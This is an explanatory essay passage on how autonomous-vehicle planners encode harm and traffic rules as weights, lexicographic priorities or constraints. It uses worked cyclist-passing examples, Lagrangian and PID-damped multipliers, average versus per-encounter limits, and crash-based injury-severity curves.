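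Tesla tried this approach on public roads. In October 2020 it added a "rolling stop" to Full Self-Driving Beta, its driver-assistance software, which let the car pass through some junctions with stop signs without stopping. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2022), submitted to the US regulator, lists seven conditions. The driver had to have switched the function on, the junction had to have stop signs on every approach, and the car had to be travelling below 5.6 miles per hour (9 km/h). Every road into the junction had to have a speed limit of 30 miles per hour or less. The car also had to have good visibility and detect no relevant moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby. If any condition failed, the car stopped completely. The design thus treated protecting people as a strict requirement and obeying the stop sign as a flexible one, much as Gerdes and Thornton had recommended.

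Tesla met the regulator, NHTSA, on 10 and 19 January 2022 to discuss the function, and on 20 January it decided to recall all 53,822 cars that had it. The remedy was a software update that disabled the rolling stop. Tesla reported that it knew of no crashes, injuries or deaths related to the function. NHTSA's letter acknowledging the recall, *Vehicle May Fail to Stop at Stop Sign* (2022), states that failing to stop at a stop sign can increase the risk of a crash. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, wrote on Twitter that "there were no safety issues" (Insurance Journal, 2022), although the company's letter to owners, *Important Safety Recall*, described a defect related to motor vehicle safety.

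The recall suggests that a manufacturer in the United States cannot openly program its cars to break an explicit traffic rule for convenience, even if it knows of no injury. It is not evidence that rolling stops are dangerous when nobody is near, because neither document includes an estimate of the risk. The recall was formally voluntary, so the regulator never had to rule on that question. A year later, according to Fortune (2023), Tesla recalled all 362,758 vehicles with the software, partly because they might not stop completely or follow speed limits.

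D'Amato and colleagues (2022) likewise treat explicit traffic rules as constraints. Under their principles, a car may break a rule only if a collision is imminent, the car cannot avoid it lawfully, following the rule would cause greater harm, and the manoeuvre breaches no duty to anyone else. These conditions resemble the necessity defence in American law, which excuses an offence when somebody had no reasonable alternative and prevented more harm than they caused. A car may not break a rule to save time or because human drivers are speeding.

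They add a political reason to obey the traffic code. If automated cars follow the code, legislators can change how the cars drive by changing it. A company that thinks a rule is pointless should raise it with the regulator instead of giving the rule a low weight in its software. This is a good reply to the argument from human habits, because neither drivers nor software companies have a mandate to decide which traffic rules matter.

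A self-driving car that treats the law as a constraint can still get past an obstacle, because the law leaves room for exceptions and interpretation. Some traffic codes let drivers enter the oncoming lane only to avoid a hazard or obstruction. D'Amato and colleagues would let the car count a double-parked vehicle as an obstruction and pass it when that is reasonably safe. A slow cyclist is a harder case. No collision is imminent, so on a road with a double yellow line the car has to wait behind the cyclist unless the local code allows drivers to cross the line to pass.

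Laufer and colleagues call a constraint that enforces an ethical or social standard "values-driven". They list putting a value in the wrong part of the problem as one way optimisation goes wrong. In this example, the requirement to stop at a stop sign could have been written mathematically as either a cost or a constraint.

### One priority at a time

Lexicographic ordering avoids weighing one priority against another. The planner compares two paths on the most important rule, and uses the next rule only if the paths tie. The name comes from the way a dictionary sorts words, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same.

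Planners normally find the best path by solving a series of problems. The planner first finds the smallest violation of the top rule. It then adds a constraint that this violation must not increase, minimises the violation of the next rule, and continues down the list. The thesis *Prioritized Obstacle Avoidance in Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles* used lexicographic optimisation to rank obstacles by the cost of crashing into them, and Wang and colleagues built an "ethical decision-making platform" on the method in 2020. *Learning to Drive Ethically* (2025) describes a framework of this type that ranks road users and reduces the risk of collision for each in turn.

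Later planners rank categories of rules. Halder, Christ and Althoff (2023), in *Lexicographic Mixed-Integer Motion Planning with STL Constraints*, rank collision avoidance first, followed by traffic rules, reaching the destination and comfort. Collision avoidance is a hard constraint, and if the planner cannot find a collision-free path, it triggers a separate emergency manoeuvre. Among the remaining rules, the car may break a less important one to satisfy a more important one, for example by crossing a red light to avoid blocking an ambulance. They tested the method on 1,780 simulated traffic scenes.

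In the running example, a planner that ranks harm above delay makes the car wait. With only three options, any weight on harm above 10/9 leads to the same choice. When the options vary continuously, no weight can reproduce the ordering. At w = 1,000, ten seconds of delay outweigh any difference in harm smaller than 0.01 units, and a larger weight lowers that threshold but doesn't eliminate it. Penlington and colleagues cite a 1954 proof that no single score can represent a lexicographic order over two or more continuous quantities.

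This strictness also makes the method hard to accept. Suppose that following the cyclist for another ten minutes would reduce the expected harm from 1 unit to 0.99, preventing one serious injury in a hundred million such encounters. A lexicographic planner would always choose the delay, as if the weight on harm were infinite.

Defenders can reply that a rule should have a threshold, below which further improvement doesn't count. Halder and colleagues score only violations, so a car gains nothing by doing better than a rule requires. In the running example, a threshold on harm is the same as a limit at that level. The ranking adds an instruction for when no option meets the limit, which is to reduce the excess harm as far as possible before considering anything else.

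The threshold does not completely fix the method, because if every option exceeds it, a 0.01-unit reduction in harm again justifies any delay. A designer could treat small differences as ties, but this can make the preferences circular. Suppose differences of less than 1 unit count as ties, and three paths have harms of 1, 1.9 and 2.8 units and delays of 10, 5 and 0 seconds. The planner prefers the second path to the first and the third to the second, because each pair ties on harm and it then chooses the shorter delay. But it prefers the first to the third, because the first causes 1.8 units less harm.

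In practice, a planner that solves for one priority at a time can also settle on a path that suits the top rules and miss a better one. Penlington and colleagues tested this with a vehicle that cuts in front of the car and brakes for a traffic jam, in 15 variations. The standard method stayed behind the traffic every time, although moving into the free lane would have satisfied the higher-ranked rules and been better for reaching the destination. Their own method keeps all the rules in one weighted sum and gradually reduces the relative weights of the less important ones. It changed lane in 14 variations and did better by the lexicographic standard in 13. In one of the other two, the vehicle cutting in pushed the car onto the shoulder. Across all 15, their method's average violation of the top rule, which covers collisions and clearance, was 0.0038, against 0.00006 for the standard method.

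The new method would reproduce a strict ranking only if it ran forever. With the published settings, it stops after 480 steps. At that point, the collision rule has about 22 times the weight of the lowest of the five rules, keeping to the lane, but only about twice the weight of the second, staying on the correct carriageway. The finished planner can therefore still give up a little clearance for a better position on the road.

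## Why can no weight reach some trade-offs, and what works instead?

In the running example, a weighted sum can make the car pass the cyclist at once or wait, but never pass slowly. With a weight of w on harm, the totals are 10w for passing at once, 6 + 6w for passing slowly and 10 + w for waiting. Passing slowly has a lower total than passing at once only if w is above 1.5, and a lower total than waiting only if w is below 0.8, so no weight gives it the lowest total.

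Passing slowly is still a sensible choice, because neither alternative is both quicker and safer. A designer who considers 6 units of expected harm acceptable would want this manoeuvre. A limit of 6 units, by contrast, selects it without tuning.

### The shape of the trade-off

The figures 1.5 and 0.8 are seconds of delay per unit of harm avoided. Slowing down for the pass adds 6 seconds and avoids 4 units of harm, or 1.5 seconds per unit. Waiting instead adds another 4 seconds and avoids another 5 units, or 0.8 seconds per unit. Any weight high enough to justify 1.5 seconds per unit also justifies 0.8, so the car never chooses to slow down and pass.

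A graph with delay along the bottom and harm up the side shows the same thing. The straight line from passing at once to waiting reaches 4.6 units of harm at a delay of 6 seconds. Passing slowly causes 6 units, so its point lies above the line. The lower edge of such a graph is called its convex envelope, and it has the shape of a string pulled tight beneath all the points. Here it is the line between the two extremes. Fixed penalisation can select only options on the envelope. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) defines the corresponding set for learned policies, which contains every policy that is best for some choice of weights. If passing slowly caused 4 units of harm instead of 6, its point would fall below the line, and any weight between 1 and 1.33 would select it.

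When the curve has no such dent, a weight and a limit can produce the same result. In the earlier passing-speed example, each further second of delay prevents less harm than the one before, so every speed is best at some weight. A limit of 6 units gives a speed of 8.4 m/s, and so does a weight of 0.66. But the easiest way to find that weight is to solve the problem with the limit first.

### Penalising only the excess

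A penalty can select the slow pass if it applies only to harm above the limit:

**minimise: task cost + c × (harm above the limit)**

With a limit of 6 units, passing at once is 4 units over and has a total of 4c. Passing slowly and waiting stay within the limit, so their totals are just their delays, 6 and 10. The car passes slowly whenever 4c is more than 6, so any c above 1.5 works. Values of 2, 20 and 2,000 all give the same result, so the designer no longer has to find one narrow range. The slack variable in the previous section works the same way, with M in place of c. Ramirez and colleagues exempt penalties of this kind from their criticism of fixed penalisation.

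Harm below the limit adds no penalty, so training does not favor 2 units of harm over 6 when the delay is the same. Adding a small ordinary weight on all harm, such as 0.1, fixes this without changing the choice in the example. A very large c can also make training unstable, as any large weight can.

### The case against fixed penalisation

Ramirez and colleagues use a problem small enough to solve by hand, adapted from Degrave and Korshunova, to prove that weights can fail. The task is to minimise cos(x) while keeping sin(x) at or below a limit, with x between 0 and 90 degrees. For the car, cos(x) could be the delay, sin(x) the harm, and x how boldly it passes. At 0 degrees the car waits, with a delay of 1 and no harm, and at 90 degrees it passes at full speed, with no delay and a harm of 1.

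If the limit on harm is 0.5, the best solution is 30 degrees, where the harm is 0.5 and the delay is 0.87. With a fixed weight c, the total is cos(x) + c sin(x), which is 1 at 0 degrees and c at 90 degrees. Between these ends, the total curves above the straight line joining them. At c = 1, for example, it is 1.37 at 30 degrees but only 1 at either end. The lowest total is therefore always at an end, at 90 degrees when c is below 1 and at 0 degrees when c is above 1. No weight gives 30 degrees, so the car either exceeds the limit or makes no progress.

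They also show that if the task cost and the harm are both convex, then under standard conditions some weight gives the same solution as the limit. A function is convex if a straight line between any two points on its graph never dips below the graph, which is true of both formulas in the speed example. With neural networks, the task cost and the harm are rarely convex. Checking for a dent near the limit would mean solving the constrained problem, and the designer would then no longer need a weight.

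Even where a suitable weight exists, finding it can take several training runs. Ramirez and colleagues trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits and aimed to leave about half of its connections active. They tried a low and a high weight, then kept narrowing the interval between them. The search took seven complete training runs, which left 84.5%, 25.3%, 68.1%, 54.2%, 39.0%, 46.9% and finally 50.5% of the connections active. A method that adjusts the weight during training can reach the target in one run, which takes less than 2% longer than an ordinary run. The network got at least 99.96% of its training examples right every time, so missing the target did no visible damage here, and the benefit of the second method was shorter computing time.

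In another of their experiments, the requirement conflicted with accuracy. Half of the 400 data points were in class 0, and the classifier had to give class 0 an average probability of at least 70%. The researchers tried 20 fixed weights from 0 to 100. The 14 smallest gave an average between 50% and 54%, the next one gave 75%, and the rest gave 89% or more. They then used the same 20 numbers as step sizes for a method that adjusts the weight automatically, and 15 of them gave an average of 70%. Accuracy was 84% in those runs, compared with 74% for the fixed weight that came closest to 70%.

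This shows only that a good weight can be hard to find. Ramirez and colleagues concede that a finer search between 1 and 2.15 might well find one. The automatic method settled on a weight of about 1.83 in its successful runs, which suggests searching near that value. The gap in accuracy probably comes from the fixed weight overshooting the target by five percentage points, since accuracy fell steeply as the average probability rose, from 96% in a run with an average of 60% to about 50% in one with an average of 89%.

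Ramirez and colleagues' argument about accountability does not depend on the shape of the trade-off curve. Engineers adjust weights all the time, so lowering one to gain performance can pass for ordinary tuning. In the running example, lowering w from 1.2 to 1.1 raises the expected harm from 1 unit to 10 but would look trivial in a log of software changes. Raising a limit on expected harm from 1 unit to 10 openly changes the requirement. A company that uses a weight can still measure and publish the resulting harm, as Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge, but it has no stated limit to compare that harm with. For a product that a regulator has to approve, the accountability argument seems to be their strongest.

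They also answer five objections:

| Objection | Reply |
|---|---|
| Some aims are preferences with no clear threshold, and a penalty describes them better. | They agree, and restrict their case to non-negotiable requirements. |
| Fixed penalties are simple and work with standard training software. | Adjusting the weight uses nearly all the same software and added about 2% to 5% to the time per run. |
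| A moderately tuned penalty often gives an acceptable result. | An acceptable compromise is not the same as meeting a requirement. |
| Constrained problems are hard to solve, and training may swing back and forth or fail. | The penalised problem is just as irregular, and it moves the difficulty into choosing the weight. |
| A network that meets a limit on its training data may break it on new data. | A penalty gives no better assurance. |

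The objection about new data is the most serious for a car, which may stay within a limit of 6 units of harm in a simulator and exceed it on a real street. The reply is correct as a comparison, but the limit's main advantage is still incomplete, because nobody can hold a manufacturer to a stated level of harm without measuring harm on the road. The lack of a clear threshold is also a difficulty, since a limit of 6 units is no more obviously right than a limit of 5.

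### Letting the training adjust the weight

The automatic method in these experiments is the Lagrangian method, after the mathematician Joseph-Louis Lagrange. It replaces the fixed weight with a multiplier, λ, that changes during training:

**minimise: task cost + λ × (harm − limit)**

**next λ = λ + step size × (harm − limit), or zero if that is negative**

λ rises while the car exceeds the limit, so harm counts for more, and falls while the car is below it, so the task cost counts for more again. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the multiplier as "a learned price of constraint violation". If the step size is zero, λ never changes and the method becomes fixed penalisation.

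In reinforcement learning, the usual setting for this method is a constrained Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process describes a task as a series of steps. At each step the system is in some state, takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. The constrained version gives every step a cost as well, and sets a limit on the total:

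**maximise: expected total reward, subject to expected total cost ≤ limit**

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Game-Theoretic Risk-Shaped Reinforcement Learning for Safe Autonomous Driving*, use this framework for a car. The state includes nearby vehicles and traffic lights, and the actions include braking and changing lanes. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, explain why the framework is so popular. The cost accumulates in the same way as the reward, so subtracting λ times the cost from the reward at each step produces one ordinary reward. Any standard learning algorithm can then maximise it. (A later section describes how well driving agents trained this way perform.)

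In the cyclist example, λ starts at 0, the step size is 0.1, and the limit is 6 units. In each round, the car chooses the manoeuvre with the lowest total for the current λ.

| Round | λ | Manoeuvre | Harm − limit | Next λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Pass at once | +4 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.4 | Pass at once | +4 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.8 | Pass at once | +4 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 1.2 | Wait | −5 | 0.7 |
| 5 | 0.7 | Pass at once | +4 | 1.1 |

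The car waits when λ is above 10/9 and passes at once when λ is below it. From round 5 onwards, the values repeat every nine rounds. In each cycle the car passes at once five times and waits four times, so the harm averages exactly 6 units per round. But the car never passes slowly, because λ is a weight in each round, and no weight selects the slow pass.

An engineer who stops the training in the wrong round therefore gets a car that always passes at once. *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2023) criticises much of the earlier theory because its guarantees let violations in some rounds cancel against excessive caution in others, so they do not show that any single policy meets the limit. *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (2023) gives an example in which a standard method was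 still oscillating when training ended, and its final policy broke the constraint.

*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) shows that the problem arises even in very simple tasks. In its example, a robot must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the rest as possible in a third place between them. For almost any pair of weights, the best policy breaks at least one requirement. It either spends half its time in the third place, which leaves too little for the two regions, or stays in one region forever. When both weights equal 1, every policy gets the same score, so the weights don't help choose between them.

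Their solution is to keep updating the multiplier λ after training, while the robot works. λ then records which requirement has fallen behind, and the policy receives it as an input. Over a long enough period, the robot is certain to meet its requirements on average. This is a good way to divide a robot's time between two regions, but in the cyclist example, whether the car waits for a cyclist would depend on how it treated the previous few.

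### Damping the swings

A learned policy usually changes its probabilities gradually, but it can still swing between passing too often and waiting too often. Suppose the car has been passing too often, so λ has climbed above 10/9. Training now makes waiting more likely, but λ keeps rising until the average harm falls to the limit of 6 units. Because λ is then at its highest, training keeps making waiting more likely, and the harm drops well below the limit before λ falls back to 10/9.

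The remedy is to add a damping term that responds to the current harm:

**weight in use = λ + k × (harm − limit)**

Suppose k is 0.1 and λ is 1.3. The weight in use is 1.5 when the harm is 2 units over the limit, and 1.3 when the harm is at the limit, where the extra term is zero. When the harm is 2 units under, the weight is 1.1, which is already low enough to favour passing again. The preference therefore reverses sooner, and the swings shrink. Engineers call this proportional-integral (PI) control, because λ sums past violations and the extra term is proportional to the present one. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (2020) introduced it for learned multipliers.

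Damping allows the Lagrangian method to solve the cosine problem. Ramirez and colleagues report that the damped version found the correct solution at every limit they tested, whereas the undamped version circled round it or got stuck at one end. *Dual Optimistic Ascent (PI Control) is the Augmented Lagrangian Method in Disguise* (2025) helps explain the difference. It proves that, when the requirement is for a quantity to equal a set value, damping has the same effect as adding the square of the violation to the objective. Like a penalty on excess harm, this squared term makes points in a dent reachable.

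The multiplier also has to be tuned. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a multiplier that reacts too slowly lets the policy break the limit, and one that reacts too strongly makes it overcautious. In the experiment in *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs*, a damped multiplier removed the swings but left the policy far from the best available. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) proposes a more elaborate controller that estimates disturbances and compensates for them. It has so far worked in simulation. Neither refinement helps much when violations become very rare. Hu and colleagues observe that methods of this type often fail to eliminate violations completely, because a policy that seldom breaks the limit has few examples to learn from.

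### Safe on average

In the cosine problem, training adjusts a single number, so a damped method has to settle on an intermediate value. A policy that gives each manoeuvre a probability can instead meet the limit by mixing the extremes. If the car passes at once 5/9 of the time and waits 4/9 of the time, its expected harm is 5/9 × 10 + 4/9 × 1 = 6 units. Its average delay is 4/9 × 10, or about 4.4 seconds, compared with 6 seconds for always passing slowly. So if the limit applies to average harm, the mixture is the correct answer, and a damped Lagrangian method will settle on it.

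Mixing makes every point on the straight line between passing at once and waiting available, which fills in the dent in the trade-off curve. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) proves more generally that, for a broad class of policies that can act at random, weights and limits give the same set of best trade-offs. But a weight cannot pick out the mixture that meets the limit, because at w = 10/9, passing at once, waiting and every mixture of the two have the same total.

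The mixture causes six serious injuries per million encounters, the same as the slow pass. Someone who cares only about the total should prefer the mixture, because it saves 1.6 seconds per encounter. But about 5.6 of the six injured cyclists would be among those the car passed at once. Each of those cyclists faced 10 units of expected harm, the same as if the car had no limit. A safer manoeuvre would have taken only 6 seconds, but waiting for other people let the car meet its limit without choosing that manoeuvre.

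If the car decides at random each time, every cyclist faces the same 6 units before the decision, but a lottery is an odd way to protect someone when the car could pass slowly. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) says that random policies can be "clearly undesirable or even unethical", and gives the example of tossing a coin to decide a patient's treatment. Random policies are also hard for other road users to predict. McMahan (2024), in *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, asks the reader to imagine a self-driving car that changes lanes at random.

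The defence fails altogether when an average covers different situations. Suppose half of all encounters happen on wide roads, where passing immediately causes 2 units of harm, and half on narrow roads, where it causes 10. The average is 6, so the car can pass every cyclist immediately and still meet the limit. People who cycle on narrow roads then always get the dangerous pass. Making the car's choices predictable wouldn't help them, because no lottery is involved.

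Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, found the same effect in language models and named it safety compensation. If one answer scores −10 for harmfulness and another scores 5, the average of −2.5 is below a limit of zero, although the second answer is unsafe. Their starting model met the limit on average, but nearly half of its answers were unsafe. Further training under the average limit did not make it safer, because it already met that limit.

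### Limits on every encounter

The alternative is to apply the limit to each encounter separately. Geisslinger and colleagues' planner does this with its maximum acceptable risk. A stricter option is a worst-case limit, which applies to everything that could happen.

| Type of limit | Requirement in the cyclist example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Average | Expected harm over all encounters is at most 6 units | Pass at once 5/9 of the time, otherwise wait (4.4 s average delay) |
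| Per-encounter | Expected harm of every manoeuvre is at most 6 units | Pass slowly (6 s delay) |
| Worst-case | No possible outcome includes an injury | No manoeuvre qualifies |

*Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021) compares a limit on average damage with a guaranteed limit in a simple task. Each time the system goes left, it gains one point and suffers one unit of damage. When it goes right, the episode ends. With a guaranteed limit of 5 units, the best policy goes left exactly five times and then right. With an average limit of 5, the best policy goes left with probability 5/6 at every step. Its damage averages 5 units but exceeds 5 in a third of episodes and 10 in about 13%. To meet the guaranteed limit, the system must track how much damage it has already done, which a standard policy does not do.

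Average limits are especially weak against rare disasters, because an outcome that becomes ten times worse and ten times rarer leaves the average unchanged. *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves that the best policy under an average limit can exceed a limit on the running total by any amount. One compromise is conditional value at risk, the average over the worst cases, where the designer chooses what share of all cases to count. *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) trains a car to handle road junctions using this measure instead of the overall average. In the cyclist example, the expected harm in the worst half of encounters is 10 units under the mixture and 6 under slow passing, so a limit of 6 on this measure would rule out the mixture.

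Another compromise limits the probability that anything unsafe happens during a trip. That probability is hard to calculate directly, so according to Wachi and colleagues, some researchers limit the expected number of unsafe time steps instead. The expected number is never smaller than the probability, so keeping it below a limit keeps the probability below that limit too. But the two limits are not equivalent, as *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out. For example, if a car spends ten time steps in danger on one trip in a thousand, the expected number is 0.01, ten times the probability of 0.001.

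A penalty on excess harm can enforce a limit on each encounter if designers calculate the excess separately for each one. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) describes training language models with a penalty that starts only when the average harmfulness of their answers exceeds a threshold. For the car, such a penalty would allow the mixture, since its average is exactly 6 units. Peng and colleagues penalised the excess on every answer, so that safe answers could not offset unsafe ones, and the number of unsafe answers fell. In the cyclist example, a penalty on each manoeuvre adds 4c whenever the car passes at once, however often it waits for other people. With c above 1.5, the car always passes slowly.

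Limits on individual cases are harder to meet in training. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* warns that enforcing a limit on every answer makes training brittle, because training then has to deal with the single worst violation. Peng and colleagues also consider a perfect guarantee very difficult, if not impossible, so they use a penalty. Forbidding random behaviour makes the best policy hard to compute. McMahan notes that finding the best non-random policy under an average limit is NP-hard, meaning no known method solves every large case exactly in a reasonable time. McMahan also presents an efficient algorithm for approximate solutions.

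A ban on any possibility of injury is useless on a road, because even a car that waits might hit the cyclist. A worst-case limit becomes practical when it applies to something the car can control, such as its speed or the gap it leaves. For example, engineers could require a gap of at least 1.5 metres at every moment of a pass. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) describes such moment-by-moment limits as significantly harder for a learning system than limits on a total. Designers often enforce them with a separate safety filter, which checks each action the policy proposes and blocks or corrects unsafe ones.

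## How can harm be measured well enough to penalise it?

A weight or limit on harm is useful only if the car can estimate, within a fraction of a second, how much harm each manoeuvre might do. Geisslinger and colleagues' planner multiplies the probability of a collision by a score for how badly it would injure someone. *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, 2024) explains in detail where both numbers come from.

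### The chance of a collision

The sensors give the cyclist's approximate current position, but the planner also needs the cyclist's likely positions over the next two seconds. A neural network predicts these from up to two seconds of past movement, the positions of nearby road users and a map. For every tenth of a second, it gives a most likely position and a spread around it, as a two-dimensional bell curve. The planner then calculates the collision probability as the share of the curve that the car's body would cover at that moment.

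The estimated chance of a collision is very sensitive to the spread in the cyclist's position. Considering only sideways movement, suppose the car leaves a gap of 1.2 metres and the cyclist's position has a standard deviation of 32 centimetres. The chance that the cyclist strays far enough to touch the car is about 1 in 11,000. If the true standard deviation is 40 centimetres, the chance is 1 in 740, or 15 times as high.

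Geisslinger acknowledges that the method tends to underestimate risk. The bell curve extends beyond the road, so it assigns some of the probability to places the cyclist could not be. The method also ignores the possibility that the sensors have put the cyclist in the wrong place or missed them. Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Estimation for Automated Driving*, deliberately overestimate it. They cover each road user with overlapping circles that extend slightly beyond the real outline, so the estimate cannot be too low unless the predicted positions are wrong. A car using their method will therefore sometimes wait when it could have passed safely.

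*Learning to Drive Ethically* calculates a collision probability only if the outlines of the car and the other road user would overlap on their most likely paths, and otherwise sets it to zero. This shortcut suits overtaking badly because, taken literally, the formula assigns no risk to a pass that leaves the cyclist 20 centimetres of space. The system also used the recorded paths of cyclists and pedestrians, with random noise added, instead of predictions, so it had better information about their future movements than a car on a real street would.

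### From speed to injury

To estimate severity, the planner calculates Δv, the change of speed that the collision would force on each party:

**Δv for A = m_B / (m_A + m_B) × relative speed**

Here m_A and m_B are the masses of the two parties. If they travel at speeds v_A and v_B, with an angle α between their directions, their relative speed is √(v_A² + v_B² − 2v_A v_B cos α). If they move in the same direction, this is the difference between their speeds. The formula for Δv follows from conservation of momentum if the two parties stick together on impact. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) makes the same simplification.

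Suppose a 1,500 kg car travelling at 10 m/s runs into the back of a 90 kg cyclist riding at 5 m/s. The relative speed is 5 m/s, and after the impact both move at 9.7 m/s. The cyclist's Δv is 1,500/1,590 × 5 = 4.7 m/s, and the car's is 90/1,590 × 5 = 0.3 m/s. The two values always add up to the relative speed, and the lighter party has the larger Δv. In a head-on collision at the same speeds, the cyclist's Δv would be 14.2 m/s.

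A logistic curve, which is S-shaped and stays between 0 and 1, converts Δv into harm:

**harm = 1 / (1 + e^(c₀ − c₁Δv − c_area))**

The coefficients c₀ and c₁ set where the curve rises and how steeply, and c_area adjusts for which part of the vehicle is hit. Geisslinger and colleagues fitted the coefficients to the Crash Report Sampling System, a US sample of police-reported crashes. They used separate curves for people inside vehicles and people without protection. With invented values of 4 for c₀, 0.4 for c₁ and zero for c_area, the cyclist's harm is 0.11 in a collision from behind and 0.84 in a head-on collision.

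This number is an estimate of the probability that the person suffers a MAIS3+ injury. The Abbreviated Injury Scale grades each injury from 1 (minor) to 6 (untreatable), and the MAIS, or Maximum Abbreviated Injury Scale, is the grade of a person's worst injury. MAIS3+ therefore means at least one injury of grade 3 (serious) or higher. In the running example, passing at once carries a 1 in 11,000 chance of a collision and a harm of 0.11, so the risk is about 10 serious injuries per million passes. With the wider spread of 40 centimetres, it would be about 150.

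The curve never reaches zero, and with the invented values it gives a harm of 0.018 even when Δv is zero. Geisslinger considers this unimportant because no collisions should occur at that value. But when a car hits a cyclist, the car's Δv is only 0.3 m/s, so the curve may assign its occupants harm that they are very unlikely to suffer. The formula also treats every collision as if the car swept the cyclist along. A wing mirror that clips a handlebar changes the rider's speed much less, but the rider may still fall under the wheels.

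Other researchers have refined or replaced parts of this model. Tolksdorf and colleagues allow a different severity function for each pair of colliding parts, such as one car's front and another's side. Pickering and Burnham (2022), in *Predicting Autonomous Vehicle Collision Injury Severity Levels for Ethical Decision Making*, use how far a car's front crumples to estimate the danger to its occupants when it hits a wall. They count the risk as low up to 0.59 metres, the depth that their example car's crumple zone can absorb. *Will it stop?* (2026) takes its probabilities from tests of emergency braking systems. It fits a curve for the chance that the braking fails at each approach speed, then combines this with the probability of injury at that speed. Physical tests avoid having to predict what people will do, but they cover only staged situations.

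### Value judgements inside the score

Choosing MAIS3+ as the threshold is partly a moral decision. A broken thigh bone and a fatal head injury both count as 3+, while simple fractures usually rate only 2 and so do not count. Geisslinger and colleagues chose not to decide whether death is worse than a lifelong disability, but scoring the two alike is hardly neutral.

*EPSM* (2025), a metric for judging a car's perception software, ranks death above serious injury. It reserves scores from 0.8 to 1 for collisions with at least a 50% chance of death, and scores from 0.4 to 0.8 for other collisions with at least a 50% chance of death or serious injury. The score can jump between these bands. If a collision has a 60% chance of killing or seriously injuring someone, it scores 0.48 when the chance of death is 49% and 0.8 when it is 50%. A planner that minimised this score would put great weight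 on lowering the chance of death from 50% to 49%.

Pickering and Burnham note that age also affects how badly people are hurt, but they hold it fixed to keep the model and the ethics simple. Geisslinger leaves out age and sex because German and European guidelines forbid weighing people by personal characteristics. Such a rule is meant to stop a car from choosing its victim by age, but in ordinary traffic it also stops the car from giving a frail cyclist more room than a fit one.

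The score leaves out property damage, which the German guidelines rank below injury to people. It also leaves out harm to animals, although the same guidelines only require the car to put people first. Fear adds nothing to the score unless the car might also touch someone. A cyclist who gives up riding after several close passes has lost something, but the recorded harm is zero. The supervising module that Suryana and colleagues tested did include a score for the cyclist's comfort, so this omission is a choice. The score also doesn't compare the injury with what would have happened to the person otherwise, a comparison that some accounts of harm require.

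### Thin data and uncertain predictions

Crash records leave out many collisions in which nobody was badly hurt. A cyclist who is knocked over at low speed and rides home may never call the police. Serious injuries are therefore over-represented among recorded low-speed collisions, so an injury-risk curve fitted to those records will probably be too high at low speeds.

Some familiar injury statistics are hard to use. Pickering and Burnham cite British and American studies in which about a third of severe pedestrian injuries happened at impact speeds below roughly 30 km/h. That share does not give the probability of severe injury at those speeds, which also depends on how many pedestrians were hit at those speeds without being severely injured. One of the British studies had only 108 pedestrian collisions, so each speed band contained few severe cases.

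*Benefit evaluation of V2X-enhanced braking in view obstructed crossing use cases* (2025) fits injury risk curves to German crash records. For one type of collision, the chance of severe or fatal injury is above 20% at 20 km/h and almost 80% at 60 km/h. Curves fitted to different outcomes can be inconsistent with one another. *Momentum-Based Access and Speed Control for Improved Safety in Heterogeneous Road Networks* (2025) plots US curves for rear-end collisions and notes that the curve for injuries of grade 1 or above is inconsistent with those for more severe injuries when Δv is over 85 km/h. Its values are too low in that range, since anyone with a grade 3 injury also counts as having an injury of grade 1 or above.

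Some biases are easier to remove. In the US data, Geisslinger found that a crash into the driver's side of a car caused more harm on average than the same crash into the passenger side, because the driver's seat is occupied more often. A planner using the raw curve would have been penalised less for hitting other cars on the passenger side. Geisslinger prevented this by making the curve the same for both sides.

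Recognition errors affect the estimated severity as well as the estimated probability. If the car mistakes the cyclist for another 1,500 kg car, the estimated Δv falls from 4.7 to 2.5 m/s, and the planner uses the curve for people inside a vehicle.

The planner must also turn the risks at many moments into one number for the whole path. Suppose the probability of a collision is 1% at each of the 20 time steps in a two-second plan. If the steps were independent, the chance of at least one collision would be 18%. But a cyclist who is well clear of the car at one moment will probably still be clear a tenth of a second later, so the true figure is lower. The network predicts a separate bell curve for each step, but not how the steps are linked. Geisslinger and colleagues therefore use the maximum risk over time, which here is 1%, the lowest figure consistent with the predictions. As a result,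 driving right beside a cyclist for two seconds can score the same as being that close for a tenth of a second.

### Penalising collisions instead

Gerdes and Thornton's three rules avoid many of these problems by ranking collisions instead of injuries. But under these rules, a light bump counts the same as a violent crash. Suppose slowing from 10 to 7 m/s would not change the chance of hitting the cyclist. The cyclist's Δv would fall from 4.7 to 1.9 m/s, and the harm, on the invented curve, from 0.11 to 0.04. A penalty on collisions would stay the same, so it would not encourage the car to slow down, or to brake once a collision had become unavoidable. And if the cyclist swerved into the kerb to get away from the car, no penalty would apply because the two had not collided.

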